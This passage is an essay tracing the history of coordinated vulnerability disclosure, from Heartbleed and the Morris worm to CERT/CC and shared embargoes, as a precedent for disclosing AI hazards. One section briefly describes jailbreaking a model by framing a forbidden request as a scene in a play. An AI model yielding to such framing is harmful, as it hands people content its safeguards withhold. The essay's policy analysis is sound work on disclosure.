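# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a precedent for disclosing AI hazards

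## What a vulnerability is and why one discoverer's choice affects everyone

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to whoever can repair it and publishing the details later, on a date that depends on the repair or on a deadline. Software companies, independent researchers and public agencies developed the practice over roughly forty years. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, credits it with helping to get flaws repaired sooner after discovery in many cases. AI developers and researchers now face a similar choice when they find something dangerous, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards or a research result that would help someone build a weapon. How well the rules for security flaws suit these hazards depends on the problem the rules were meant to solve, most of which can be illustrated with a single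 flaw.

### Heartbleed, from discovery to patch

The flaw was in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites use to encrypt traffic. In March 2012 the project released a version with a feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL's code did not check that the stated length matched the message's actual length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive them back, followed by whatever was next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the secret keys that protect the site's traffic.

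An error of this kind is a vulnerability, a flaw in a product that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. An exploit is working code or instructions that use a vulnerability. An exploit for this flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, was easy to write. The patch, a change to the product that removes the vulnerability, was also easy to write. It made the server discard any message whose stated length exceeded its real length.

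Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, reconstructed the sequence of events. Neel Mehta of Google discovered the flaw on or before 21 March 2014, and Google began repairing its own servers that day. Mehta was the finder, meaning the person, team or AI system that discovers a flaw. The OpenSSL project was the vendor, meaning whoever makes the product and can fix it, even if they give it away. Google told the vendor on 1 April. Until then Heartbleed was a zero-day in the strictest sense, a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know of or has had no time to fix. CloudFlare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had received a private warning and patched on 31 March, a day before the vendor heard.

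Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security-testing firm, then found the same flaw on the morning of 3 April while adding features to their test tools. They reported it to Finland's National Cyber Security Centre, which acted as coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps set the publication date. Jussi Eronen, who worked there, recalled in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (2014) that the report arrived about five hours after the discovery, and that his team spent the next few days reproducing the fault and preparing the technical report.

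Meanwhile, the people who already knew of the flaw had agreed not to publish it for a period, known as an embargo. The timeline in Danen's (2014) message in the same mailing-list thread gives 9 April as the planned publication date. On the afternoon of 7 April, the Finnish centre told OpenSSL what Codenomicon had found, and about two hours later OpenSSL published its warning. According to the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*, the project feared that if two groups knew of the flaw, attackers might know too.

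A patch protects only those who install it. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable at the start. Two days after publication, 11% were still vulnerable, and in early June, almost two months after publication, 3% were. The first attack in the network traffic they monitored came 21 and a half hours after the announcement. They found no earlier attacks, but they had recordings from only four networks, so this is good evidence against indiscriminate scanning but weak evidence against a quiet attack on a chosen target. Even a patched site could still be at risk, because an intruder might already have its secret key. Of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April, only a tenth replaced their security certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key.

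Even after a more orderly disclosure, users have to race to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. Lachlan Davidson reported a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to Meta on 29 November 2025, and the patch came out on 3 December. A working exploit was circulating about 30 hours later, according to Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). By 5 December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under attack, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025).

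### What a finder can do

Someone in Mehta's position can keep quiet, sell the discovery, report it privately or publish it at once. The finder loses nothing by keeping quiet and may avoid a quarrel with the vendor. A finder who runs servers can also fix their own and leave everyone else's exposed, which is roughly what Google was accused of doing. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, told the Illawarra Mercury that the company had been "very selfish". The security analyst Patrick Gray thought it perfectly reasonable for Google to fix its own machines first, and doubted that eleven more days mattered for a bug already two years old. That defence works only if nobody else was about to find the bug, and Codenomicon found it within a fortnight.

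If the finder sells a vulnerability, the effect on users depends on the buyer. The vendor may buy the report through a bug bounty, a programme that pays finders, often on condition of secrecy, and then users get a patch. A buyer who wants to break into computers wants the vendor not to find out, because the purchase keeps its value for as long as the vendor is unaware of the vulnerability. The finder and the buyer then profit while every user of the product bears the risk.

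A private report gives the vendor time to prepare a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. Users benefit if the vendor uses that time, but until then they face a risk that nobody has told them about. Early warnings also tend to pass between people who already know each other. Facebook, Akamai and CloudFlare heard about Heartbleed before the public did, but Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business did not.

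Full disclosure means publishing all details at once, whether or not a patch exists. It ends that favouritism and puts pressure on the vendor, but it also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw. CERT/CC, a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, cautions in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* that a public warning without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. Full disclosure would have been a bad choice for Heartbleed because website operators could not switch off the Heartbeat feature in a settings file. They had to rebuild the software, which was probably more work than installing a patch.

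### The unilateralist's curse

By 6 April 2014, the people who knew about Heartbleed included staff at Google, CloudFlare, Akamai, Codenomicon, OpenSSL, Red Hat and the Finnish centre. Any one of them could have made it public with a single message, and for decent reasons. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this situation and gave a simple model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

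Suppose that several people can each take an action that would in fact do harm, and that all of them care only about the common good. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Errors fall in both directions, so the average estimate may be quite accurate, but whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate. The larger the group, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth. If *p* is the chance that any one person wrongly judges the action good, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

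Suppose ten people have each found the same dangerous flaw, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With five finders it would be 41%, and with twenty, 88%. The risk grows with the number of finders even if none of them is careless or greedy.

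The 65% figure assumes that the ten finders err independently, but real finders read the same advisories and talk to one another. If the ten worked in two teams of five, and team-mates always judged alike, there would be only two separate judgements and the figure would drop to 19%. If all ten always agreed, it would be 10%. The 65% is therefore better read as a warning that risk grows with the number of independent judgements than as a forecast, and a community in which people share their reasoning should do better than the formula predicts.

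Bostrom and colleagues propose sharing reasoning as one remedy, though they point out that with a dangerous secret, sharing may itself be the harm. If people can't share their reasoning, each can adjust their own judgment privately. One person's decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably judged the action harmful, so that person should want stronger evidence than they would if they were alone. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only when the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error. People can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, a custom or a majority vote. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists suspended recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on guidelines. An embargo under a coordinator also works by deference,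 since a participant may think the date is wrong and still keep to it.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses game theory to model how far individuals can reduce the unilateralist's curse by correcting for it privately. In its example, fifteen scientists each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a paper is harmful, and the paper is in fact harmful. If they all follow their own judgement, somebody publishes about 99% of the time. In the equilibrium the post derives, a scientist who favours publication goes ahead only about 15% of the time, which lowers the risk to roughly 43%. A majority vote is much more effective than this individual restraint, reducing the risk to below 2%.

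A different complaint is that defiance has often done good. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, also on LessWrong, lists people such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that a general rule of conformity would be one more drag on progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Their principle would seemingly have required Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, to keep them secret, unless the imagined vote included outsiders. The complaint is especially strong in computer security, because the model assumes that everyone wants the common good, and a vendor with an embarrassing flaw also wants to avoid embarrassment. The curse is a reason for finders to distrust their own solitary estimate, but not a reason to let the vendor decide alone. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem where any one party can block an action, because good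 actions then happen too rarely. For example, if every vendor must consent to a publication date, the slowest vendor can block publication.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepted the model and asked where it matters in practice. A chemist who sends a doubtful drug candidate on to trials does little harm, because the trials are meant to catch the mistake. The curse is a problem where no such safeguard exists. Armstrong identified three such areas, rare catastrophes, weak regulation and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three.

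### Why silence is not safe

Staying silent about a vulnerability doesn't fix it, and protects users only until somebody else finds it. As CERT/CC puts it in its guide, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." When someone else independently finds the same flaw, security practitioners call it rediscovery. Researchers who have measured how often this happens disagree somewhat, but AI tools appear to be making it more common. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were submitting the same flaw while it was still under embargo.

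Unlike Codenomicon, a second finder may keep the flaw secret or exploit it. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known of Heartbleed for at least two years, which the agency denied. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published evidence that someone may have exploited it as early as November 2013. Attacks through Heartbleed left no trace on the server, so victims had little chance of finding out whether they had been attacked.

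Who the other finders are matters as much as how many there are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, publishing an easily found danger does little harm, because they probably know it already. When they are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery can give them the help they need to attack. Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013, scientists who believed they had found a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not stop withheld its genetic sequence. That kept the sequence from poisoners, but also from most of the laboratories that might have worked on a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacterium, their tests contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins could not stop the toxin.

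### Three AI hazards and four questions

The AI hazard closest to a software flaw is the jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user might present a forbidden request as a scene in a play, and the model then supplies instructions it would refuse if asked directly. The vendor is obvious, but according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, many AI companies have no official way to report jailbreaks, and others impose secrecy terms that keep a finder from ever warning governments or rival developers.

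A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would cause serious harm if misused. One example is finding exploitable software flaws, which the most advanced models can now do on their own at unprecedented speed and scale, according to an abstract by the policy expert Melissa Hathaway, reproduced in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). A model that does this is working as built, and the same ability helps people who want to repair software.

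Hazardous findings are research results whose publication could help someone cause serious harm, whether a person or an AI system produced them. The standard example is from 2001, when Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would show someone how to defeat the smallpox vaccine. No vendor could issue a patch, as one often can for a software vulnerability. Some experts still thought publication was useful, because it prompted work on smallpox drugs that do not depend on the vaccine.

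Four questions bring out how far each of these resembles Heartbleed.

1. Who can fix it? For Heartbleed, a small volunteer-run project could, with a few lines of code.
2. How long does a fix take to reach users? The largest sites needed a day or two. Others had not finished after two months, and a direct email made a difference: when Durumeric and colleagues wrote to a random half of the remaining operators, 39.5% had begun patching eight days later, against 26.8% of those they had not yet contacted.
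3. Who else is likely to find it? A Finnish company did, within two weeks, and possibly others years earlier.
4. Who decides when it is published? Google chose when to tell OpenSSL, and the insiders had settled on 9 April. Codenomicon's discovery overturned that plan, although Codenomicon had not published a word.

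## Secrecy, full disclosure and the quarrel between them, 1988–2001

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student at Cornell University released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next across the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 machines, mostly at universities and research laboratories. The Morris worm, named after the student, got in through vulnerabilities in two common Unix programs, one for routing email and one for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords and spread between machines that trusted each other. It destroyed no files, but its copies took up so much processing time that many computers became unusable.

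Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traced that figure to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the computers at MIT. Someone then applied that rate to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users at other sites estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

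Programmers at Berkeley had patches for both flaws within two days, but they had no reliable way to tell people. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. Many administrators did not know whom to alert. Some disconnected their machines, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from news of the patches.

On 14 November DARPA, the US military's research agency, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. The coordinator, now known as CERT/CC, had five staff and more than a hundred specialists on call, but no power to give orders. William Scherlis, one of two DARPA computer scientists who had led the response to the worm, recalled that they wanted a place where institutions could share information they might not want to make public.

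### Closed lists and slow vendors

Administrators already had private channels. Burt (1987), in *Unix Security Mailing List reborn*, set out who could join a list devoted largely to holes in Unix systems. Applicants generally had to run a machine at a company, a government body or an educational institution. Home computers and student-run workstations did not qualify. Over the previous year, the list had received plenty of applications but no articles.

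By October 1989, Neil Gorsuch was running a Unix security mailing list to warn administrators of serious dangers before they became common knowledge. In *Security mailing list*, Gorsuch (1989) called it an "excellent compromise" between secrecy and teaching the world to break into computers. Gorsuch no longer accepted control of a workstation as proof of identity, because workstations had become so easy to break into. Someone running the same flawed software on a home machine would get no warning from the list.

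Private warnings were also of limited use if the vendor did nothing. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly not supplied patches for the flaws it used. Users told GAO that vendors often held a fix until the next software release, which could be six to nine months away. Officials at one large vendor explained that they had to prepare about a dozen versions of each patch and check that none opened a new hole. They also could not trace all their customers, and sending a patch to thousands of them could cost millions of dollars.

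Even a prompt patch could put other users at risk. In October 1988, Berkeley sent out a fix for a flaw in FTPD, a program for transferring files. Over the next two months, intruders used that flaw to enter machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation. Mitre had patched many of its computers but missed the one they entered. Livermore had patched its Berkeley systems, but it also had machines from a vendor that had not released a patch, and its staff could not write their own without the source code. GAO pointed out that a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, although it did not establish that these intruders had learned of the flaw that way. If they had, Berkeley's patch had endangered another vendor's customers, the problem that shared embargoes later tried to solve.

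In its early years, CERT published nothing about a flaw until a fix was available, so a vendor could still put off the bad news by delaying the repair. The security writer Bruce Schneier later recalled flaws that stayed open for years and vendors that threatened researchers who wanted to speak publicly. GAO's interviews support complaints of delays lasting months, but the claim that they lasted years comes mostly from people who were arguing for publication. Even CERT's defenders, though, admitted that some vendors ignored reports.

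### Bugtraq and what full disclosure meant

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list about vulnerabilities, on 5 November 1993. Anyone could post, and at first no one moderated the messages. *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of how hackers became security professionals, describes people at NASA exchanging messages there with hackers from the underground. The first post in the list's archive was about a recent CERT advisory. The first reply, from a mathematician at the University of Florida, praised it for giving the facts without "a bunch of legal noise".

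CERT's advisories usually named the flawed program and the vendors that had patches, but left out how the flaw worked. In *Pro Disclosure*, posted on Bugtraq, Corey (1994) complained that anyone whose system was not listed had to guess whether it was vulnerable. Corey argued that instructions for reproducing the flaw would let administrators test their own machines, and perhaps repair the program instead of removing it in a panic. Corey's example was a long-known hole in sendmail, the email program that the Morris worm had attacked. Users found workarounds and the maintainers issued a new version only after someone posted instructions for exploiting the hole.

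Vixie (1994), in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, defended CERT a few hours later. He agreed that attackers usually knew about a flaw first, and that CERT often heard of it only because somebody had noticed a break-in. He also wanted the details published sooner. But he saw no way to inform only "the good guys", and thought CERT's vague warnings did the least harm. People who agreed that some attackers already knew about a flaw could still disagree about publishing it, because publication would also inform other attackers.

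Full disclosure was often milder in practice than its name suggests. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, wrote that exploits often appeared on full-disclosure lists, but that workarounds and home-made patches were more common. Rauch was a founder of the company that maintained Bugtraq, so this account was sympathetic to full disclosure. Many finders told the vendor first. Bugtraq's moderator, Aleph One (1999), encouraged this in *Administrivia*, suggesting that finders give a vendor one or two weeks to respond and post the flaw if no answer came. The deadline applied only to the vendor's reply, and a patch could take longer.

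Rauch's main example was a flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server that someone published in 1999 together with an exploit. Millions of machines were vulnerable. According to Rauch, patches quickly followed and relatively few machines were attacked. But Rauch gave no count of the attacks, and a fast patch after publication does not show that Microsoft would have been slow if the flaw had not been published.

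A more informative comparison comes from Weld Pond, a member of the L0pht, a Boston hacker group that regularly published the security flaws it found. In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, Weld Pond reported that Microsoft and Lotus had recently been fixing flaws found by the L0pht within two weeks, while researchers who didn't intend to go public got a very different response. The L0pht may also have sent clearer reports about worse flaws, but the difference is what we would expect if vendors were responding to the threat of publicity.

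Publicizing a flaw did not always persuade the vendor to fix it. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access to a Windows NT machine copy its scrambled passwords. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw but a reminder to protect administrator accounts. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* describes many such replies, in which vendors dismissed flaws as "theoretical" and blamed the hackers. The L0pht, a hacker group, took "make the theoretical practical" as its motto, and hackers released tools that people with little technical skill could use.

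### What attackers already knew

Supporters of full disclosure liked to cite a quarrel among Victorian locksmiths. In London in 1851, an American named Alfred Hobbs picked two English locks reputed to be unpickable, and some people objected that discussing weak locks in public would teach burglars their trade. Others replied that burglars already knew it, and that honest buyers needed to learn about the weaknesses.

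According to SecurityFocus' *The Realities of Disclosure*, computer intruders prized private exploits and shared them only with people they trusted, until somebody leaked one. Rauch added that flaws reported only to a vendor often seemed to surface before the patch was released.

The comparison with locks does not hold for exploits. A burglar who reads about a weak lock still has to learn to pick it and then visit each house. Once someone has written an exploit, people who do not understand it can easily copy it and run it against thousands of machines. If skilled attackers already know about a flaw, that is therefore a good reason to publish a description of it, but a much weaker reason to publish a working exploit.

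Rauch also thought that open discussion taught programmers to avoid whole classes of error. New exploits for buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for, had supposedly slowed from ten a week to a trickle. This was too hopeful, since Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web servers in July 2001, used a buffer overrun, as the Morris worm had in 1988.

### Culp's charge of "information anarchy"

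Scott Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, which received reports of flaws in the company's products. In October 2001, a few weeks after another worm, Nimda, had spread through Microsoft systems, Culp argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that the security community had supplied the "blueprints" for that year's worms. He named Code Red, Nimda, Ramen, Lion and Sadmind. All five had exploited flaws for which step-by-step instructions were already public. Some, he wrote, used the same exploit code, and even the same file names, as the published instructions.

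If Culp was right about the file names, at least some of the worm writers had copied published work. The copying does not show how many of the worms would have existed without publication. Culp conceded that clever attackers would still write worms, and claimed only that publication let "relative novices" do so too.

He also disputed the claim that publication spurred users into protecting themselves. Patches for all these flaws had been available before the worms appeared, in some cases for as much as a year, yet few people had installed them. He argued that an administrator did not need to know how a flaw worked to fix it, just as someone with a headache does not need to know how to cause one before taking an aspirin. This was a fair point about customers waiting for Microsoft's next patch, but not about the administrators Corey had in mind, who had source code and wanted to know whether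 their own version was vulnerable.

Culp wanted researchers to report a flaw privately, work with the vendor until a patch was ready, and then publish which products the flaw affected, what damage it could do and how to remove it, but not how to exploit it. The worms had struck after the patches came out, so an embargo that ended with the patch would not have stopped them. Culp's case therefore depended on withholding the exploit details even after the patch was released.

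Large companies and security vendors liked the essay, but "nearly everyone else" panned it, according to The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). That article was itself hostile, so its account of the reaction may be biased. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes. But a handful of security professionals had also begun to challenge full disclosure openly, according to USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures*.

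### Schneier's reply

Schneier (2001) gave the fullest answer, in *Crypto-Gram Newsletter*. He described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. Danger rises when someone discovers the flaw and rises further as news of it spreads. It jumps when somebody writes an exploit and falls when the patch comes out, though never to zero. The area under the curve, which he called the "Window of Exposure", is the total danger. Advocates of secrecy try to keep the curve low, while advocates of publication try to make it short.

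The choice then depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a secret flaw carries one unit of danger a week and stays open for 100 weeks, for a total of 100. Publishing it raises the danger to 20 units a week. Publication is the better choice if the vendor then produces a patch in three weeks, for a total of 60 before the patch, but not if the vendor takes eight weeks, for a total of 160. Published exploit code also increases the danger that remains after the patch, which is when the worms of 2001 did their damage.

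Schneier believed that publishing flaws did more good than harm, because vendors had been slow to fix them before publication became common and had become much quicker since. He also thought that vague announcements would not have the same effect, because vendors denied flaws until someone demonstrated them with code. As an example of how secrecy affected customers, he cited Niels Ferguson, who had found a weakness in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical, and without the details, potential buyers could not check whether Ferguson or Intel was right.

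Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied that there really was a fire, because the flaws existed whether or not anyone announced them. This is a good answer to the charge that finders create the danger, but a published exploit helps attackers in a way that a fire warning does not normally help arsonists.

Schneier accepted much of this. He called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits, though he defended demonstration code for research and admitted that the line between the two was unclear. He also opposed publishing a flaw in a critical system, such as air traffic control, if nobody could easily fix it and exploiting it would cause serious harm. Publicity helps by putting pressure on whoever can make the repair, so it is of little use when nobody can.

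### Facts, and who should bear the risk

Much of this quarrel was about checkable facts. Both sides could have compared dates to test whether vendors patch faster under threat of publication, but in 2001 they relied on anecdotes, and researchers made systematic measurements only later. Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers' campaign with helping to push Microsoft into declaring security its highest priority in 2002. That is plausible, but the announcement also came within months of the Code Red and Nimda worms, which had embarrassed the company in front of its customers.

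*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) provided a little evidence on attacks by following three flaws through their life cycles. Systems stayed vulnerable long after fixes were available, and intrusions seemed to take off when someone automated the attack, rather than when the flaw became public. This finding supports restricting ready-made exploits, the one restriction that Culp and Schneier both wanted. But three cases cannot settle the matter, and a detailed description of a flaw may help someone automate an attack. *Windows of Vulnerability* also noted that no study had confirmed or refuted the common belief that old flaws with available patches caused most break-ins.

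Data could not have settled other parts of the quarrel. A skilled administrator could use a published exploit to test a network the same day. A scientist who looked after a laboratory's computers part-time, as many did in GAO's account, might first hear of the flaw when an intruder used it. Full disclosure helped the administrator but put the scientist at some risk, while secrecy left both dependent on the vendor. Culp thought a vendor's first duty was to its customers, and that the "self-described security community" had no right to put them at risk. Schneier thought vendors had caused the risk by selling poor software, and he wanted the law to make them liable for it. Until then, he saw publicity as the only way to get their attention.

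The two men disagreed less about procedure than their rhetoric suggested. Schneier wanted finders to give vendors a few weeks' notice and then publish as promised. In November 2001 Microsoft announced a plan for a common standard on reporting flaws, which included 30 days of secrecy. eWeek's *Microsofts Grand Security Plan* (2001) found that the plan had drawn both criticism and praise. CERT had once waited for a patch however long it took, but it now gave vendors 45 days before telling the public, though it told its paying subscribers immediately.

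## Reporting rules, coordinators and shared embargoes, 2000–2018

When Culp and Schneier argued about publication in 2001, two written policies already specified how much time a vendor should get. The pseudonymous researcher rain forest puppy (2000) wrote the first, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, after hearing too many vendors complain that they "were never given a chance" or that finders had broken some unwritten rule about notice. He posted it on Bugtraq in June 2000 and invited others to copy it. After receiving more than 400 suggestions, he published a revision, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000).

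Under the revised policy, the finder emails the vendor, who has five working days to reply. Automatic replies do not count. If the vendor stays silent, the finder should publish. A vendor who replies must send updates at least every five working days, and in return the finder should allow whatever time the repair needs, "within fair reason". The policy therefore limits how long a vendor can stay silent, but not how long it can take to repair the flaw. It offers finders public credit as their reward and strongly discourages payment, which could look like extortion.

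Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that, from 9 October 2000, CERT/CC would publish vulnerabilities after 45 days whether or not a patch existed. It could publish sooner if attacks had begun, or later if the repair required changing an established technical standard. According to Government Technology, it would not publish exploits. The announcement described 45 days as a balance between the public's need to know and the vendor's need for time, but gave no calculation for the number.

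### The draft that nobody adopted

In February 2002, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal tried to turn such habits into a common rule by submitting a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards. Christey worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Wysopal, the L0pht member who had called himself Weld Pond, worked at the security company @stake.

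*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) required vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days. Christey and Wysopal had considered five business days, close to Rain Forest Puppy's limit, but rejected this because working weeks and holidays differ between countries. The vendor should then send updates every seven days and try to repair the flaw within 30 days. If it could not, it had to explain why, and the finder should allow more time to a vendor acting in good faith. After the patch came out, the vendor could ask the finder to withhold details useful to attackers for a "grace period" of up to 30 days.

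The grace period was a compromise on the question that had divided Culp and Schneier. Customers would get time to install the patch before researchers got the details. But the draft warned vendors and customers not to assume that withholding details would prevent an exploit, because anyone could compare the patched program with the old one and work out what had changed.

The draft never became a standard. Christey said that he and Wysopal had withdrawn it because many people in the IETF's security group doubted that a body for technical protocols should regulate human behaviour. A member of an IETF mailing list had blamed a lack of interest, but that is less convincing, since ten early reviewers had sent in about 600 comments. eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* reported that much of the criticism concerned the definition of "responsible" disclosure. Some researchers and administrators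 wanted less than the draft's 30 days, and some vendors wanted more.

Vendors and security companies then wrote their own guidelines through the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS), founded in September 2002. Its members included Microsoft and Oracle, according to IT World Canada's *Group issues framework for vulnerability reports*. The 2003 draft asked researchers to keep their discoveries quiet voluntarily and to follow a strict procedure for dealing with vendors, according to Fisher's *OIS Releases Vulnerability Reporting Plan* (2003). Independent finders had little reason to see a group of companies as neutral, and Christey had already complained that OIS offered no open discussion. By the following summer, security experts were criticising the guidelines, according to Fisher's *OIS Fights Internet Danger* (2004).

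A dispute in 2005 showed why finders might be wary. Michael Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems, an OIS member, and planned to show at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas that an attacker could run code on Cisco's routers. Cisco had released a patch in April for the flaw he would use. Both companies still tried to stop the talk, and workers cut its pages out of the conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway, and both companies sued him the same day. He settled a day later by accepting a court order not to discuss the material further. None of the written policies protected a finder from legal action by a vendor, even after the vendor had released a patch.

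### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

The term "responsible disclosure" implied that anyone who disagreed was irresponsible. Wysopal suggested "coordinated disclosure" on Twitter, and Microsoft adopted the word "coordinated" in July 2010. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), by Katie Moussouris, explained that "responsible" meant different things to different people and that using it kept restarting the same argument.

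Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) changed the name more than the procedure, and acknowledged that the new policy was not "a huge departure". The policy still asked finders to report privately and let the vendor test an update before they published details. Its main addition was an exception that let the finder and vendor warn the public before a patch was ready if attacks were already under way. Outsiders can often verify that attacks have started, so this exception was easier to apply than a judgment about whether the vendor was being slow.

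Microsoft set no deadline. It wanted finder and vendor to agree on one in each case, and pointed out that a patch that failed on even 1% of machines could affect millions of customers. That is a good reason for careful testing, but it also left a finder with no agreed remedy when negotiations dragged on. The time limits in the four policies look like this:

| Policy | First reply | Progress reports | Repair or publication | Details after the patch |
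|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy 2.0 (2000) | 5 working days | Every 5 working days | No fixed limit if the vendor cooperates | Finder may publish |
| CERT/CC (2000) | Not fixed | Not fixed | Publication after 45 days, with or without a patch | CERT/CC withholds exploits |
| IETF draft (2002) | 7 days | Every 7 days | Vendor should try to repair within 30 days | Finder should withhold for up to 30 days if asked |
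| Microsoft (2010) | Not fixed | "Timely" | By agreement | Not fixed |

ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard first published in February 2014 (ISO, 2014), covers how vendors should receive vulnerability reports and tell users about repairs. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers what vendors do internally between those two steps. The second edition of 29147 (ISO, 2018) adds that coordination is especially important when a flaw affects several vendors. It applies to vendors "who choose to practice" disclosure, so it gives finders no power over those who don't. ISO confirmed that edition in 2024 and marked it for revision in September 2025.

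### From report to installed patch

CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two questions that participants keep asking: "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?" The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "no one". A typical case has five steps.

1. **Report.** The finder sends the vendor everything needed to reproduce the flaw, including any test code. Christey and Wysopal wanted vendors to accept reports from people who were not customers, because some companies would only talk to callers with a support contract.
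2. **Validation.** The vendor checks that the flaw is real and how serious it is. A finder may have managed only to crash a program by feeding it a long string of letters, but a more skilled attacker might turn the same error into control of the machine. The vendor should also look for the same mistake elsewhere in its products, or its customers will soon need another patch.
3. **Fix.** The vendor writes and tests a patch, or finds a workaround such as switching off a feature. The finder can often help by trying to break the patch before its release.
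4. **Publication.** Finder and vendor publish on the same day, ideally with the patch. The flaw gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number.
5. **Installation.** Users install the patch, which they may have to test on their own systems first. Christey and Wysopal asked customers not to wait for a demonstration before they acted.

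A finder can do all this without a coordinator if the vendor answers its email. If it doesn't, the finder can ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff first check the report and may turn down even a valid one if the flaw is minor or they are too busy. If they accept it, they try to reach the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt, so the vendor gains no time by ignoring them.

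That date gives a coordinator most of its leverage, since the coordinator cannot force anyone to write a patch. A coordinator may also have contacts at the vendor, or more credibility than an unknown researcher. But Christey and Wysopal warned that it won't necessarily have a better address for the vendor than the finder does. If the vendor never answers, the best remaining option may be to tell users how to protect themselves without a patch.

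A flaw that affects many vendors also needs a coordinator. When vendors share faulty code, the first to release a patch may expose the others' customers, as Berkeley's FTPD patch may have done in 1988. A coordinator can find the affected vendors, tell them all and negotiate a single release date.

But as with the unilateralist's curse, the risk of a leak grows with the number of participants. If 50 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking during an embargo, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The coordinator has to weigh that risk against the harm to anyone left out. The balance differed in two famous embargoes.

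### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as www.bank.example into the numerical addresses that computers use. A computer usually sends its query to a resolver, a server often run by an internet provider. The resolver queries the servers responsible for that name and stores the answer for later users. In 2008 most resolvers attached a random number from 0 to 65,535 to each query and accepted the first reply that carried the same number. An attacker who guessed the number before the real reply arrived could make the resolver store a false address and send the bank's customers to a fake site.

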